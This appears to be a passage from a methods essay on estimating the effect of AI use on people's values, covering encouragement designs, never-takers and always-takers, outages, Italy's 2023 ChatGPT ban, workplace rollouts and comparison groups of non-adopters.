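Offering a bigger reward for using AI doesn't solve the problem of refusers, because principled refusers are never-takers, people who go without AI in both groups. They cancel out of the calculation, so the estimate doesn't measure AI's effect on them. If a bigger reward did persuade some of them, the estimate would also include people who refuse AI for a small reward but accept it for a large one, though it would still exclude the most committed refusers.

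The estimate also leaves out the always-takers, who are the adopters in the original survey. If encouragement raises use from 40% to 60%, the result describes only the 20% who used AI because they were encouraged. The 40% who took up AI on their own may react differently to using it.

Denying the comparison group access to AI solves this second problem. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed a random group of students to use AI while learning. If the other students can't use it, there are no always-takers, and everyone who uses AI in the first group is a complier. The Wald estimator then gives the effect on adopters. As the researchers point out, a school can permit AI but can't force students to use it, so the estimate still doesn't cover refusers.

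For people who already use AI, researchers could reverse the encouragement by paying a random half to stop for six months. This would study the relevant people without needing refusers. But it would measure only the effect of continuing to use AI, because the effects of three years of past use won't disappear in six months. Some participants would also take the money and keep using AI.

### Bans, outages and workplace rules

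A *natural experiment* is an event outside the researchers' control that changes who uses AI for reasons unrelated to the people affected. A natural experiment could cover longer periods and more people than a trial. No well-known study has used an outage, Italy's ban on ChatGPT or an employer's rule on AI to measure values.

Chatbot outages come closest to random assignment because server failures have nothing to do with anyone's values. If a survey were already running when a chatbot failed for an afternoon, it could compare regular users who answered during the outage with regular users who answered the day before. Values could still affect who switches to a rival chatbot and who would have been using AI that afternoon at all. A larger limitation is that outages are too short to change deeply held values, though an afternoon might reveal the sort of brief shift that Rahman and colleagues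 found.

OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks from the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Italians lost access whatever they thought of AI, so a researcher could compare how their values changed with how values changed in a country that kept access, such as Spain.

But people could get around the block with a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and those who resent being told what to do may have been the most determined to try. The ban also set off a public argument about privacy and state control, which could have changed the values of people who had never heard of ChatGPT before.

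Ordinary national surveys are too small to detect an effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on values. If 5% of Italian adults had been using ChatGPT, and losing it changed their values by 0.1 standard deviations, the national average would have moved by 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 630,000 people in each country compared. A survey of people who were already using ChatGPT before the ban would need far fewer, but it would have had to start before March 2023.

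Employers' rules are more useful for this, because they last for years and affect people who would never have chosen AI. Ford and Ford cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of a company that introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 customer support agents in stages. Agents who got it later served as a comparison for those who got it earlier, and the assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Giving the agents a values questionnaire before the first stage and again before the last would have made the rollout a study of values too.

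When the IT department rolls out AI floor by floor, values have little to do with who gets it first, but the keenest teams go first if managers volunteer their teams. Over a longer period, people who object can leave for an employer that doesn't use AI, and enthusiasts can leave companies that restrict it. Researchers can limit the bias from these moves by grouping workers according to where they worked before the employer announced its AI rule and following the ones who quit.

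Of these events, only mandates could get many principled refusers to use AI, even if some workers win religious exemptions. That makes mandates uniquely useful for studying how AI would affect refusers. But the results are hard to interpret, because being ordered to use AI may itself change refusers' values.

A company could order half its teams to use an AI assistant and the other half to use equally unwelcome ordinary software, to separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of being ordered to use it. The difference between the two groups would then be closer to the effect of AI itself, although for people who consider using AI wrong, that order is worse than one to use software they merely find tedious.

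### People who never got round to it

Researchers who can't arrange any of this can still get a better comparison group from an ordinary survey by replacing refusers with other non-adopters. This removes the most direct way that values affect AI use.

Researchers can compare AI users with the many non-adopters who aren't refusers. The published version of the German experiment by Ulloa and colleagues cites a large Japanese survey in which people's most common reasons for not using AI were that they didn't need it (39.5%) and that they didn't know how to use it (18.5%). In the U.S. Census data, about two-thirds of the non-users who gave a clear answer had not actively opted out.

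Values can still indirectly affect who lacks access to AI or has no need for it. A carpenter may have no use for a chatbot because he chose manual work, perhaps because he likes to work independently. Someone who grew up in a religious community that avoids the internet lacks access because of the community's values, which also shaped her own. Adjusting for occupation, region and upbringing helps with such cases, and is more likely to work than it is with refusers, because these traits are part of the reason these people don't use AI.

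Lack of access also stops fewer people than it used to, since anyone who wants a chatbot can usually get one free on a phone. The best cases are therefore people whose circumstances changed for reasons outside their control, such as villages that got fast internet in different years because of the order in which a company laid its cables. Even then, fast internet brings films, news and social media along with AI, and any of these could change people's values.

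Kero and colleagues' German survey is perhaps the closest thing to a study of values with this comparison group because it took place so early, but it didn't separate refusers from other non-adopters.

Separating principled refusers from other non-adopters is difficult. In the Census survey, 583 of the 2,645 non-users, or 22%, gave no clear answer on whether they had opted out. If a fifth of the people classed as other non-adopters were principled refusers, and the gap between adopters and refusers were 0.54 standard deviations, the comparison between adopters and other non-adopters would still be off by 0.11 standard deviations.

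Researchers can check this with a panel that measured people's values before ChatGPT. Among people of the same age, education and occupation, future adopters and non-adopters who aren't refusers should have had similar average scores in 2021. If their averages differed by 0.11 then, the non-adopters probably include some refusers, or one of the longer routes links values to AI use. If the difference was close to zero, a gap that appears by 2026 is much harder to attribute to who chose to use AI.
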